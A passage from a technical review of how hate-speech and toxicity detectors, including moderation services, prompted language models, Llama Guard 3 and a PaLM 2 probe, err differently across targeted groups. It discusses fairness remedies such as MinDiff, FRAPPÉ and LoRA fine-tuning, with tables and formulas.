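|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | purpose-built | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI moderation | purpose-built | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| Perspective | purpose-built | 0.588 | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek V3 | general-purpose | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general-purpose | 0.642 | 0.538 |
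| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 0.588 | 0.464 |

OpenAI's moderation service scored identical hostility almost twice as high when it was about Christians. Mistral's gave nearly the same scores for both groups. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2. The systems agreed most on the most severe slurs.

Comparing these scores across systems is risky because they measure different things and aren't error rates. A moderation service returns its confidence that a text breaks a rule, while the general-purpose models graded severity. A grade of 5 out of 10, which the prompt describes as moderate hate speech, apparently becomes about 0.44 on the common scale, and the model may still have flagged the sentence. GPT-4o's low average for Christians therefore doesn't prove that it missed more hate than OpenAI's moderation service did. A low score for "woke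 people" isn't necessarily a mistake either, since most definitions of hate speech don't protect people for their political views.

Differences between the category averages must also partly reflect how many slurs each category contains. Hate about sexual orientation scored highest, at 0.822, followed by race (0.786), gender (0.769), religion (0.737) and disability (0.719). Age was much lower, at 0.599. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems recognise hate against traditionally protected groups more readily, but their list of groups includes slurs as well as neutral names. Five of the eight names for sexual orientation are slurs, as are 15 of the 20 for race, whereas the names for age are mostly labels like "Millennials" and "Gen Z individuals".

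The general-purpose models also convert scores into verdicts unevenly across groups. The two moderation services each apply a fixed cut-off to every group, which Fasching and Lelkes estimate at 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral. The general-purpose models had no fixed cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, began to flag sentences about Christians at a score of about 0.4 and sentences about Asians at about 0.5, so the same score could lead to different verdicts. A developer who checks only the scores of such a model will not notice this.

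On positive sentences without slurs, most systems gave average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Fasching and Lelkes call these figures false positive rates, but an average of 0.1 could come from scores near 1 on a tenth of the harmless sentences or scores near 0.1 on all of them. Mistral's service gave averages above 0.1 to praise of blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers. It also gave more than 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, which OpenAI's service scored at 0.03 or less. Many moderators would also flag that praise, so only the scores for groups like blind people are clear evidence of false alarms.

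Among positive sentences, scores differed most for praise of "alt-right members", which Mistral's service scored at 0.957 and GPT-4o at 0. Claude scored praise containing racial slurs between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service scored it between 0.018 and 0.142. In this case, a single word affected the general-purpose model's score more than the purpose-built model's, although the history of trained classifiers might suggest the opposite.

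### Changing only the group's name

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, measured actual errors on newer models. In September 2026 they ran HateCheck on four general-purpose models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966. They did far better than the BERT classifiers and Perspective did in 2020, but HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data.

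Of HateCheck's templates, 421 exist in identical form for all seven groups, and 325 of those are hateful. Changing only the group's name reversed the verdict in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. To find out which groups lost by this, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\Big)$$

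Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. The formula subtracts the average error for the other six groups on the same template, so a template the model gets wrong for every group adds nothing.

Women had the highest excess false negative rates, at 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. No other group had a clear excess of missed hate in any model. Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women. If all 32 came from the shared templates, it missed about 10% of the hateful sentences about women and under 2% of the same sentences about the other groups.

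The models also had to give a short reason for each verdict. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 got wrong for women and right for another group. The criterion a human moderator would see therefore changed with the group, although the stated reasons may not describe how Hy4 reached its verdicts.

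The test relies on a sentence keeping its meaning when only the group changes, which is doubtful for women in some cases. One template threatens to murder "that woman", an ordinary way to refer to a particular person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A careful reader might call the threat against the woman violent but not hateful, although HateCheck labels both as hate. That argument does not justify Hy4 also missing "Women are just so sickening", which insults women as a group.

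Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, changes small enough to be due to chance. For immigrants, Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition covers national and ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's explanations for letting sentences through cited this omission. A more precise prompt can therefore increase the error rate for a group it omits.

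BERT's poor accuracy for women after training on Davidson's tweets seemed to come from how those tweets were labelled. But models not fine-tuned on those labels show a milder version of the same weakness, so a detector can under-protect women even without that training.

False alarms depended less on which group was named. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the templates that all groups share, its false-alarm rate was 3.6 points higher for black people (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). False alarms on counter-speech had fallen a great deal since 2020. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences (16%) that quote hate to challenge it, with the errors spread evenly over the groups. The two BERT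 classifiers and Perspective had each flagged at least two thirds of such sentences.

Real posts are harder to balance in this way. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected 13,320 of them, with 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts for each of ten target groups, including men, white people and Christians. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Each question named the group and asked whether the post was hate speech against it. The researchers varied the instructions and told the models to adopt political personas, such as left-wing libertarian or right-wing authoritarian. The persona had a modest effect on detection compared with model size and target group. The effect of the target group may partly reflect differences in what people write about each group.

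### From a general-purpose model to Llama Guard

Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's general-purpose model with 8 billion weights. It checks both what users write to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies, and it sorts harm into categories, including hate. To fine-tune a language model as a moderator, developers typically write each training example as an instruction that lists the kinds of harm, a message to check and the correct verdict. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss on the words of the verdict, so the model needs no separate classification head.

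Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well *PersonaHate* detects hate against different groups. Their test texts came from *HateBench*, for which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups, with and without prompts that disable the models' safeguards. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, which Shen and colleagues labelled by hand, marking 3,641 as hateful.

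| Groups defined by | F1 | Hateful texts missed | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 89.6 | 15% | 5% |
| Origin | 87.8 | 17% | 7% |
| Disability | 85.1 | 19% | 11% |
| Gender | 84.2 | 23% | 8% |
| Race | 83.4 | 21% | 12% |
| Sexual orientation | 78.3 | 27% | 16% |
| All groups | 85.5 | 19% | 9% |

Llama Guard 3 did worst on sexual orientation by both measures of error. Its results varied more between individual groups than between categories, with an F1 of 92.8 for Christians, 73.8 for men and 63.5 for straight people, the lowest of the 34 groups.

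Perspective's known failures involved groups other than men and straight people. The published scores don't show whether Llama Guard 3 missed hostility towards these two groups or raised false alarms. For gender as a whole, few of its flags were wrong but it missed many hateful texts, so missed hostility is the more likely explanation for men. Zhang and colleagues may also have overstated the misses, because they counted a text as flagged only if Llama Guard 3 put it in the hate category. A threat that it classified as violence would count as missed.

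### Separating hard texts from weak detectors

A low score for a group can come from the detector or from the texts. Testing other detectors on the same texts is one way to tell which. Shen and colleagues had already tested Perspective on them. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by having it label the same texts from a prompt with a definition and examples. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

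| System | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Lowest F1 by group | Highest F1 by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 22% | 13% | gay people 66.7 | Christians 93.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7% | 19% | straight people 63.5 | Christians 92.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 18% | 8% | Asians 75.4 | Christians 95.9 |

Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, while the other two studies used the score for hateful texts alone, so small differences between the rows mean little. However, all three systems did best on Christians, which suggests that the texts about Christians were easy. Each system had a different weakest group, which is harder to explain by the difficulty of the texts. Perspective scored 83.4 on straight people, 20 points above Llama Guard 3. Men were among GPT-5-mini's best groups, with a score of 91.5, but were among Llama Guard 3's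 worst.

Two other factors, the share of hateful texts in each group and chance, explain only part of the spread. F1 rises with the share of hateful texts, which ran from 39% to 55% across groups in a similar dataset that Becker and colleagues generated. At Llama Guard 3's overall error rates, that range would change F1 by less than three points. Chance matters more because each group has only about 230 texts, so a gap of a point or two, like the one between Native Americans (79.1) and Asians (80.2), isn't meaningful. The 29-point gap between the best and worst groups is too large for chance to explain, though picking the two extremes of 34 groups exaggerates it somewhat.

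Perspective's low score for gay people fits the identity-word shortcut. Shen and colleagues blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the score changed. "Gay" had the largest influence on Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, a fine-tuned model for tweets. HateBench is a severe test of this weakness because half of its prompts ask for something positive or neutral about a group. Many of its harmless texts also contain swearing. Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts, 53% of which contained swearing.

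The ranking of groups changed on human-written text. On comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Perspective scored 80.4 for gay people and 75.7 for straight people, the opposite order. A group's score therefore depends on both the detector and the texts, and a developer can't assume that the group with the lowest score on one test will also have the lowest on a platform.

HateBench doesn't cover age, but Zhang and colleagues also used a benchmark of newer kinds of hate that has separate categories for ageism and anti-Asian hate. All eleven systems that they had not fine-tuned themselves, both general-purpose and purpose-built, did worse on ageism than on anti-Asian hate. A prompted GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 52.1 on ageism and 85.5 on anti-Asian hate, while OpenAI's moderation service had 42.0 and 65.9. The exact figures need caution because the paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash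 caught 3% of ageist posts and had an F1 of 34.7, but a recall of 3% can't produce an F1 above 6 for the hateful class.

### The 508 false alarms about gay people

Becker and colleagues also repeated the original test of the detectors and reported that Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate and wrongly flagged 508. Taken at face value, these counts mean that about six in seven of Perspective's flags for this group were wrong. One harmless text that the detectors flagged begins "Gay people are awesome". Eight of the nine detectors had trouble with this group.

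Perspective could not have flagged 595 texts about gay people, because HateBench generated only 324 texts per group before removing refusals, and the new dataset that Becker and colleagues generated has only 314. The figure of 508 false alarms for gay people also conflicts with the overall results. Perspective's precision and recall in the rerun imply about 950 false alarms across all 34 groups, almost the same as the roughly 920 in the original test, where no such problem appeared. If 508 of the 950 had been about gay people, the other groups would have had far fewer than before.

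Becker and colleagues suspect that their cut-offs, which they chose to maximise F1, caused the problem, because it disappeared when they used the original results. That seems unlikely, since their cut-off for Perspective was close to the original one and applied to every group. The human labels are also an unlikely cause, because they were the same in both tests. It seems more plausible that the researchers made a mistake when selecting or counting the texts, perhaps mixing in comments from Measuring Hate Speech, which they also used in their tests. Perspective's original F1 of 66.7 is better evidence that it struggles with texts about gay people than the count of 508 is.

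The new dataset's labels are a concern because Becker and colleagues could not label its 10,953 texts by hand and used GPT-5-mini instead. OpenAI's newer moderation model had the highest F1 on these texts, 89.1, followed by Perspective with 83.5. On the original texts, which have human labels, the OpenAI model scored 83.8, slightly below TweetHate. Becker and colleagues think it benefited on the new texts because the same company made GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's labels also matched the human labels much less often for Asians and black people than for Christians, so a comparison of groups based on its labels would mix its errors with the detector's.

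### Why different models can't isolate fine-tuning

Suppose a fine-tuned model $B$ has a higher false positive rate for some group $g$ than a prompted model $A$. The difference has two parts:

$$\text{FPR}_g(B_{\text{tuned}})-\text{FPR}_g(A)=\big[\text{FPR}_g(B_{\text{tuned}})-\text{FPR}_g(B_{\text{base}})\big]+\big[\text{FPR}_g(B_{\text{base}})-\text{FPR}_g(A)\big]$$

Only the first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning. The second is the difference between two untuned models, which may have different sizes, training texts and safety training. Comparing $B$ with $A$ gives only the sum of the two brackets, not the size of each. If the two systems use different definitions of hate or different cut-offs, the sum includes those differences too.

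Models of the same kind can differ widely in how they treat a group. Wang and Song gave four models the same prompt, without fine-tuning them for the task, and the excess of missed hate against women still ranged from 0.6 to 8.3 points. Purpose-built systems differ from one another even more. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, their average scores for "woke people" ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. All the general-purpose models scored within that range, so knowing which kind of system a platform uses would not have been enough to predict how it treats that group.

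Zhang and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because they tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 67,452 machine-written texts, split roughly equally among 34 groups. The labels were based on votes from six models, including Llama Guard 3, so the new detector was trained partly on the output of a model it is compared with. The table gives F1 on four test sets.

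| Model | HateXplain | HateBench | Davidson tweets | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 69.3 | 78.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned by Zhang and colleagues | 77.1 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 78.4 |

On Measuring Hate Speech, two models with the same architecture but different fine-tuning moved in opposite directions, with Llama Guard 3 doing worse than the prompted model. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the training data and the task. Purpose-built models also do not always outperform prompted ones. A prompted Llama-3.1-70B, with about nine times as many weights, averaged 81.1.

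Zhang and colleagues picked 12 groups on which a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, did badly, and compared its scores before and after fine-tuning on all 34 groups. F1 rose from 25.5 to 87.9 for immigrants, from 9.8 to 75.5 for people with physical disabilities, from 18.6 to 68.0 for gay people and from 29.2 to 67.1 for Asians. Scores improved for every group, by 38 to 66 points, and the ranking of some groups changed. F1 was higher for Asians than for immigrants before fine-tuning, but 21 points lower afterward.

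Before training, this model could barely do the task, with an average F1 of 28 on the 12 groups, so almost any sensible training would have improved its results for all of them. A base model that already works fairly well has more room to get worse on individual groups. The F1 scores also don't show whether false alarms on content about gay people increased.

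## PaLM 2 before and after fitting to Civil Comments

PaLM 2 S, a general-purpose language model that Google released in 2023, could detect toxic comments from a prompt alone. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), the revised version of the paper by Atwood and colleagues, compares the prompted model's false positive rates for 15 groups with those of a classifier built on the same model and fitted to labelled comments. The prompt and the test comments are the same in both cases.

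### Two classifiers from one model

The prompt gives the comment first and defines "toxic" as "harmful, malicious, derogatory, threat, insult, identity attack, etc." The prompted classifier compares the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Atwood and colleagues built the trained classifier by giving the model the same prompt and fitting a logistic regression to its last-layer activations.

The trained classifier is a linear probe, so it can only reweight information the model already extracts from a comment. LoRA and full fine-tuning change the model itself and might shift the errors differently.

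The labelled comments come from the part of Civil Comments that has identity labels, in the standard split that TensorFlow distributes. Atwood and colleagues trained on 405,130 comments, chose the thresholds on 21,293 and reported results on the remaining 21,577. A comment counts as toxic, or as about a group, if even one rater labelled it that way, so a comment in which one rater in ten saw a reference to Muslims goes in the Muslim group. Some comments in that group therefore hardly concern Muslims, which probably pulls the group's ratio towards 1.

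### The ratios for 15 groups

The table gives each group's FPR ratio, measured against a reference group in the same category.

| Category | Group | Prompted | Linear probe | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Muslim | 1.89 | 2.24 | away from 1 |
| Religion | Jewish | 1.48 | 1.71 | away from 1 |
| Religion | Other religion | 1.40 | 1.32 | towards 1 |
| Religion | Hindu | 1.39 | 1.46 | away from 1 |
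| Religion | Buddhist | 0.75 | 1.08 | towards 1 |
| Gender | Transgender | 1.24 | 1.63 | away from 1 |
| Gender | Female | 1.11 | 1.05 | towards 1 |
| Gender | Other gender | 0.57 | 0.85 | towards 1 |
| Race | Black | 1.06 | 0.90 | away from 1 |
| Race | Asian | 0.95 | 0.36 | away from 1 |
| Race | Latino | 0.92 | 0.50 | away from 1 |
| Race | Other race or ethnicity | 0.91 | 0.44 | away from 1 |
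| Sexuality | Gay or lesbian | 0.90 | 1.13 | away from 1 |
| Sexuality | Other sexual orientation | 0.86 | 0.64 | away from 1 |
| Sexuality | Bisexual | 0.72 | 0.77 | towards 1 |

Ten ratios moved further from 1 and five moved closer, and the range widened from 0.57–1.89 to 0.36–2.24. On average (on a log scale), a group's false positive rate differed from its reference group's by a factor of 1.28 with the prompt and 1.52 with the probe. The AUC over the whole test set rose, so a developer judging only by AUC would have preferred the probe. Neither version matched the baselines published with the dataset, according to Atwood and colleagues, and both cost far more to run than simpler models.

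The widening is mostly in race. The spread for a category is its highest ratio divided by its lowest, including the reference group, whose ratio is 1 by definition. The spread grew from 1.2 to 2.8 for race and from 1.4 to 1.8 for sexuality. It shrank from 2.2 to 1.9 for gender and from 2.5 to 2.2 for religion. The spread for religion shrank, even though Muslims fared worse relative to Christians after training, because the prompted model had flagged comments about Buddhists less often than comments about Christians and the probe did not.

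### Which groups the ratios compare with

The paper names Christians as the reference group for religion but calls the other reference groups only the corresponding "majority". These are very likely male, white and heterosexual, which are on the list of identities that Borkan and colleagues gave their raters but missing from the table of ratios. The table also omits atheists and the four disability groups without explanation, so the study provides no evidence on disability.

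All four race ratios fell. If the reference group is white people, a higher false positive rate for comments about white people would lower all four, even if the classifier treated everyone else as before. There is some reason to suspect this from *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, in which Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) trained a wide range of networks on these comments, including BERT and its relatives. On average, the networks had the most trouble telling harmless comments from abuse when the harmless ones mentioned black, gay, Muslim or white people. Training on Civil Comments may have taught the PaLM 2 probe a similar pattern, with frequent false positives for black and white people and few for Asians and Latinos.

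The false positive rate for comments about Asians was 90% of the rate for comments about black people with the prompt, and 40% with the probe. This comparison leaves out the reference group, white people, so changes in the rate for comments about them can't explain the wider gap.

### Whether false alarms actually increased

Since a ratio can rise while both groups' rates fall, the probe may have flagged fewer harmless comments about Muslims than the prompt did. That depends on how the rate for Christians changed:

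$$\frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{Muslim, probe}}}{\text{FPR}_{\text{Muslim, prompt}}}=\frac{2.24}{1.89}\times\frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{Christian, probe}}}{\text{FPR}_{\text{Christian, prompt}}}$$

If the false-alarm rate for Christians fell by more than 16%, the rate for Muslims fell too. The same is true for Jews if the rate for Christians fell by more than 13%, and for transgender people if the rate for men fell by more than 24%. A better classifier could easily cut false alarms by more than that, in which case training helped all three groups, but less than it helped their reference groups. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether this happened or whether training harmed these groups.

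The ratios also depend on the threshold, which Atwood and colleagues chose on the validation comments without giving the criterion. A stricter threshold tends to push ratios away from 1 even if the classifier's scores stay the same. Suppose the scores of harmless comments about the reference group follow a standard normal distribution, and the scores of those about another group follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.4. A threshold of 1 flags 16% of the first group's comments and 27% of the second's, a ratio of 1.7. A threshold of 2 flags 2.3% and 5.5%, a ratio of 2.4. Ratios below 1 fall further in the same way.

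A stricter threshold for the probe could by itself explain the Muslim and Jewish figures, but not the whole table. It would hardly change the Asian ratio, which started at 0.95 but fell to 0.36, and it would not normally move the Buddhist ratio across 1. Training must have changed how the classifier ranks comments about some groups relative to others.

Several groups are also small. In Borkan and colleagues' counts, which require more than a few raters to agree, 2,499 comments refer to transgender people and 1,291 to heterosexual people. The test split holds just under 5% of the comments with identity labels, so it would include about 120 and 60 comments from these two groups. The any-rater rule adds comments to each group but also excludes from the harmless comments any that even one rater found toxic, so the true sample sizes could be larger or smaller. With 100 harmless comments and a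 false positive rate of 10%, a ratio of 1.24 would have a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.2, even if the reference rate were known exactly. The change from prompt to probe is somewhat more reliable than either ratio because both classifiers scored the same comments, but the paper gives no intervals for it.

Duchêne and colleagues scored only identities with more than 500 test comments. By that standard, the figures for transgender people should not carry much weight. The three sexuality ratios should not either if heterosexual people are the reference group, because an error in the heterosexual rate would shift all of them.

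The subjects people discuss when they mention Muslims may also explain some of PaLM 2's ratio for Muslims before fitting, since Wang and Song found that gaps in false positives shrank towards zero when sentences differed only in the group mentioned. These subjects matter less for the change in the ratio after fitting, because both classifiers scored the same comments.

The original version of the paper also gave two different causes for the increases: few-shot prompting, with labelled examples in the prompt, in the introduction, and the fine-tuned classifier in the tables. The revised introduction agrees with the tables. For Muslims, the excess over Christians rose from 89% with the prompt to 124% with the classifier trained on the activations, and for Jews it rose from 48% to 71%. The earlier introduction was almost certainly wrong, because the revised version reports no few-shot experiment.

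### Asking the model to be fair

Atwood and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps, starting with the easiest remedy, an extra sentence in the prompt. They tested three versions. In the first, they asked the model to "be as fair as possible when making a decision". In the second, they made this request for decisions about comments that mention religion, and in the third, for decisions about comments that mention one group, such as Jewish people.

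None of the added sentences worked well. With the prompted classifier, each one either raised the AUC but left the ratio high, or lowered the ratio but also reduced the AUC somewhat. According to the introduction, false positive rates for Muslims and Jews were still about 40% above the rate for Christians. That is almost no change for Jews, whose rate started 48% above the Christian rate. For Muslims, whose rate started 89% above it, more than half of the excess would have gone, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the prompts failed to reduce the gap.

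Such instructions are unlikely to help much, because equal false positive rates are a property of thousands of decisions, and the model sees one comment at a time with no record of how it classified the others. A sentence in the prompt also gives developers no setting to increase until the gap closes. However, the experiment covered only a few handwritten sentences on one model, and Atwood and colleagues say that other prompts or larger models might do better.

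*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gets around the first difficulty by showing the model several groups at once. Its method, FairToT, makes copies of a sentence that differ only in the group named and measures how much the model's hate scores vary between them. If a risk score based on this variance is high enough, a second prompt shows the model all the copies together and tells it to judge the message without regard to the group. In the paper's example, the score changes from 0.88 to 0.72 for black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 for white people, and from 0.82 to 0.73 for immigrants.

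Ren and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups on three datasets of implicit hate. This result is nearly automatic, because they instruct the model in the second prompt to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other and then measure success by how little the scores vary. Their example also wouldn't trigger the correction under their own formula, which averages two variance terms and requires a result of at least 0.35. The three original scores contribute less than 0.02, so the other term would have to be implausibly large. More importantly, equal scores on copies of a sentence don't guarantee equal false positive rates on real comments, which Atwood and colleagues measured.

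### MinDiff: a penalty during training

The second remedy changes the quantity that training minimises. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, had introduced it at Google under the name MinDiff, and Flavien Prost is also one of Atwood's co-authors. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(\hat Y,Y)+\lambda\,D(\hat Y;\,G\mid Y=0)$$

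The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is computed only on harmless comments ($Y=0$) and measures how much the scores $\hat Y$ depend on the group $G$. The developer sets $\lambda$; at zero, training is unchanged, and higher values sacrifice more accuracy to make scores more equal across groups.

For $D$, MinDiff uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a statistical measure of how different two samples are. Take harmless comments about a group with scores $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and harmless comments about the reference group with scores $b_1,\dots,b_n$:

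$$\text{MMD}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,a_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(b_i,b_j)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two scores are. Prost and colleagues used $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/l^2}$ with $l=0.1$, which is 1 for equal scores and 0.37 for scores 0.1 apart. If every harmless comment about Muslims scored 0.3 and every one about Christians scored 0.2, the MMD would be $1-2(0.37)+1=1.26$. If all of them scored the same, it would be 0. The MMD compares whole distributions, not just their averages, so driving it to zero equalises the false positive rates at every threshold.

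An earlier penalty at Google used the correlation between group and score. Prost and colleagues compared it with the MMD penalty on census records, predicting which men and women earn more than $50,000. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The MMD penalty reduced the difference to below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never reduced it below 2 points, and at its strongest setting accuracy fell to about 65%. In an unnamed Google product that flags undesirable items, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, without hurting performance on the main task. The MMD ratio is still larger than any in the PaLM 2 table.

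The penalty used for PaLM 2 excludes toxic comments, so it does not stop the classifier from missing more abuse of some groups than of others. Developers can target these gaps in false negatives by applying the penalty to toxic comments instead. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) does this by using the same loss with $Y=1$ in place of $Y=0$.

For the probe on PaLM 2 S, MinDiff gave the best trade-offs of the three remedies. Atwood and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to obtain a series of classifiers with FPR ratios closer to 1 and no significant loss of AUC. They show the trade-offs as curves but don't state how many points AUC falls for a given improvement in the ratio. They report the 15 ratios only for the classifiers without remedies, so the paper doesn't show whether reducing the gap for one group increased it for another. MinDiff also needs a training step,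 so it can't be used on the prompted classifier.

### FRAPPÉ: a correction after training

For a model that a developer can't retrain, Atwood and colleagues turned to FRAPPÉ, from Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*. It leaves the original classifier alone and trains a small second model $T$ whose output is added to the original score:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)$$

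The correction is added to the log-odds. A comment with a toxicity probability of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41. A correction of −0.5 would lower the log-odds to −0.09 and the probability to 0.48, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

Older methods of this kind applied a different adjustment to each group and had to know the group of every comment they judged. $T$ works from the comment itself, usually in the form of an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text). It needs group labels in training, but afterwards it can recognise from the text alone the sort of harmless comment that the original classifier scores too high. Its loss in Atwood and colleagues' version is

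$$L=\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{pp}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,D(\hat Y;\,G\mid Y=0)$$

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart the predictions are before and after the correction, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{pp}}$. It keeps the corrected classifier close to the original and needs no toxicity labels. The second term is the MinDiff penalty again.

Ţifrea and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression and related models, training with a penalty produces the same classifier as correcting the original classifier afterwards. The original classifier minimises the prediction loss. Changing its predictions raises the loss by an amount that depends only on how far they move, so penalising the movement is equivalent to penalising the extra loss.

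MinDiff generally did better than FRAPPÉ in Atwood and colleagues' tests, although the two might have been expected to perform equally because the probe is a logistic regression. The proof behind this expectation assumes a particular measure of distance and a correction that is linear in the same inputs. The loss used in the tests takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one the proof implies. FRAPPÉ's weaker results may therefore come from the set-up of the tests rather than from correcting scores after training.

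On the prompted classifier, FRAPPÉ reduced the FPR ratio without severely lowering the AUC, which none of the fairness instructions did. Atwood and colleagues also tested it without PaLM 2's activations, representing each comment instead with 128 numbers from a small embedding model trained on Google News. The trade-off was only slightly worse. They then added the correction trained for PaLM 2 S, unchanged, to the scores of the larger PaLM 2 L. It still brought the ratio closer to 1, though it lowered the AUC more. A developer who moves to a new model might therefore be able to keep an old correction for a while, but would do better to retrain it.

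### Other models

PaLM 2 is now several generations old, and the study covers one model, one dataset and one language. Before fitting, the gap between groups can vary widely from one prompted model to another. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) draws on published runs of 56 models, most of them older, that were asked whether each of 2,000 comments from Civil Comments was toxic. Half of the comments mention black people and half mention white people. The share of comments flagged differed between the two halves by 2.5 percentage points for AI21's J1-Large and by 11.2 for the same company's J2-Jumbo. A small gap can also come with poor accuracy. One Cohere model had a gap of only 1 point, but its accuracy was 29.7%. Flagging every comment would have given an accuracy of 29.4%, the share of comments that were toxic.

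The closest follow-up on newer models is *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025), which used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 27 billion, and GPT-4o. It kept the any-rater rule, adapted Atwood and colleagues' prompt, and compared false positive rates for comments about five religions. It doesn't replicate the table, because it reports one combined measure of the gaps, weighted by how common each group is, rather than a ratio for each religion. Even its version without a fairness remedy passes the model's answers through a logistic regression fitted to labelled comments, so there is no purely prompted model to compare with. It remains untested whether training shifts these models' errors the way it shifted PaLM 2's.

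Xian and colleagues found that, across their five datasets, fairness penalties and corrections generally gave better trade-offs than no remedy, and stronger models tended to do better. But MinDiff applied to a model's embeddings, the combination that worked best on PaLM 2, did poorly on Civil Comments when they required small gaps, despite its high accuracy. They trained on 20,000 comments, a twentieth of what Atwood and colleagues used, and Llama 3.1 8B represents each comment with 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers and so few comments, a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

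Xian and colleagues had more success with far fewer inputs. They asked the model whether the comment was toxic and, in separate prompts, whether it mentioned each of the five religions, then trained the fair classifier only on the probabilities of those answers. This method also works for GPT-4o, whose activations OpenAI doesn't release. On Civil Comments, the results were no worse without the questions about religion.

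## Low-rank and full fine-tuning compared on subgroup errors

The probe on PaLM 2 did not change the model's weights. Developers who do change how a model processes text usually choose between full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. LoRA takes much less compute and often works about as well overall. But if its restrictions mostly reduced accuracy on comments about small groups, those groups would bear most of the added errors.

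### What the rank limits

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns turns a list of $k$ activations, $x$, into a list of $d$ new ones. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The developer chooses the rank $r$, usually below 32. A typical matrix in Meta's Llama-2 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers for that matrix. LoRA with $r=8$ adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

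Writing $a_i$ for the rows of $A$ and $b_i$ for the columns of $B$ shows what the rank restricts:

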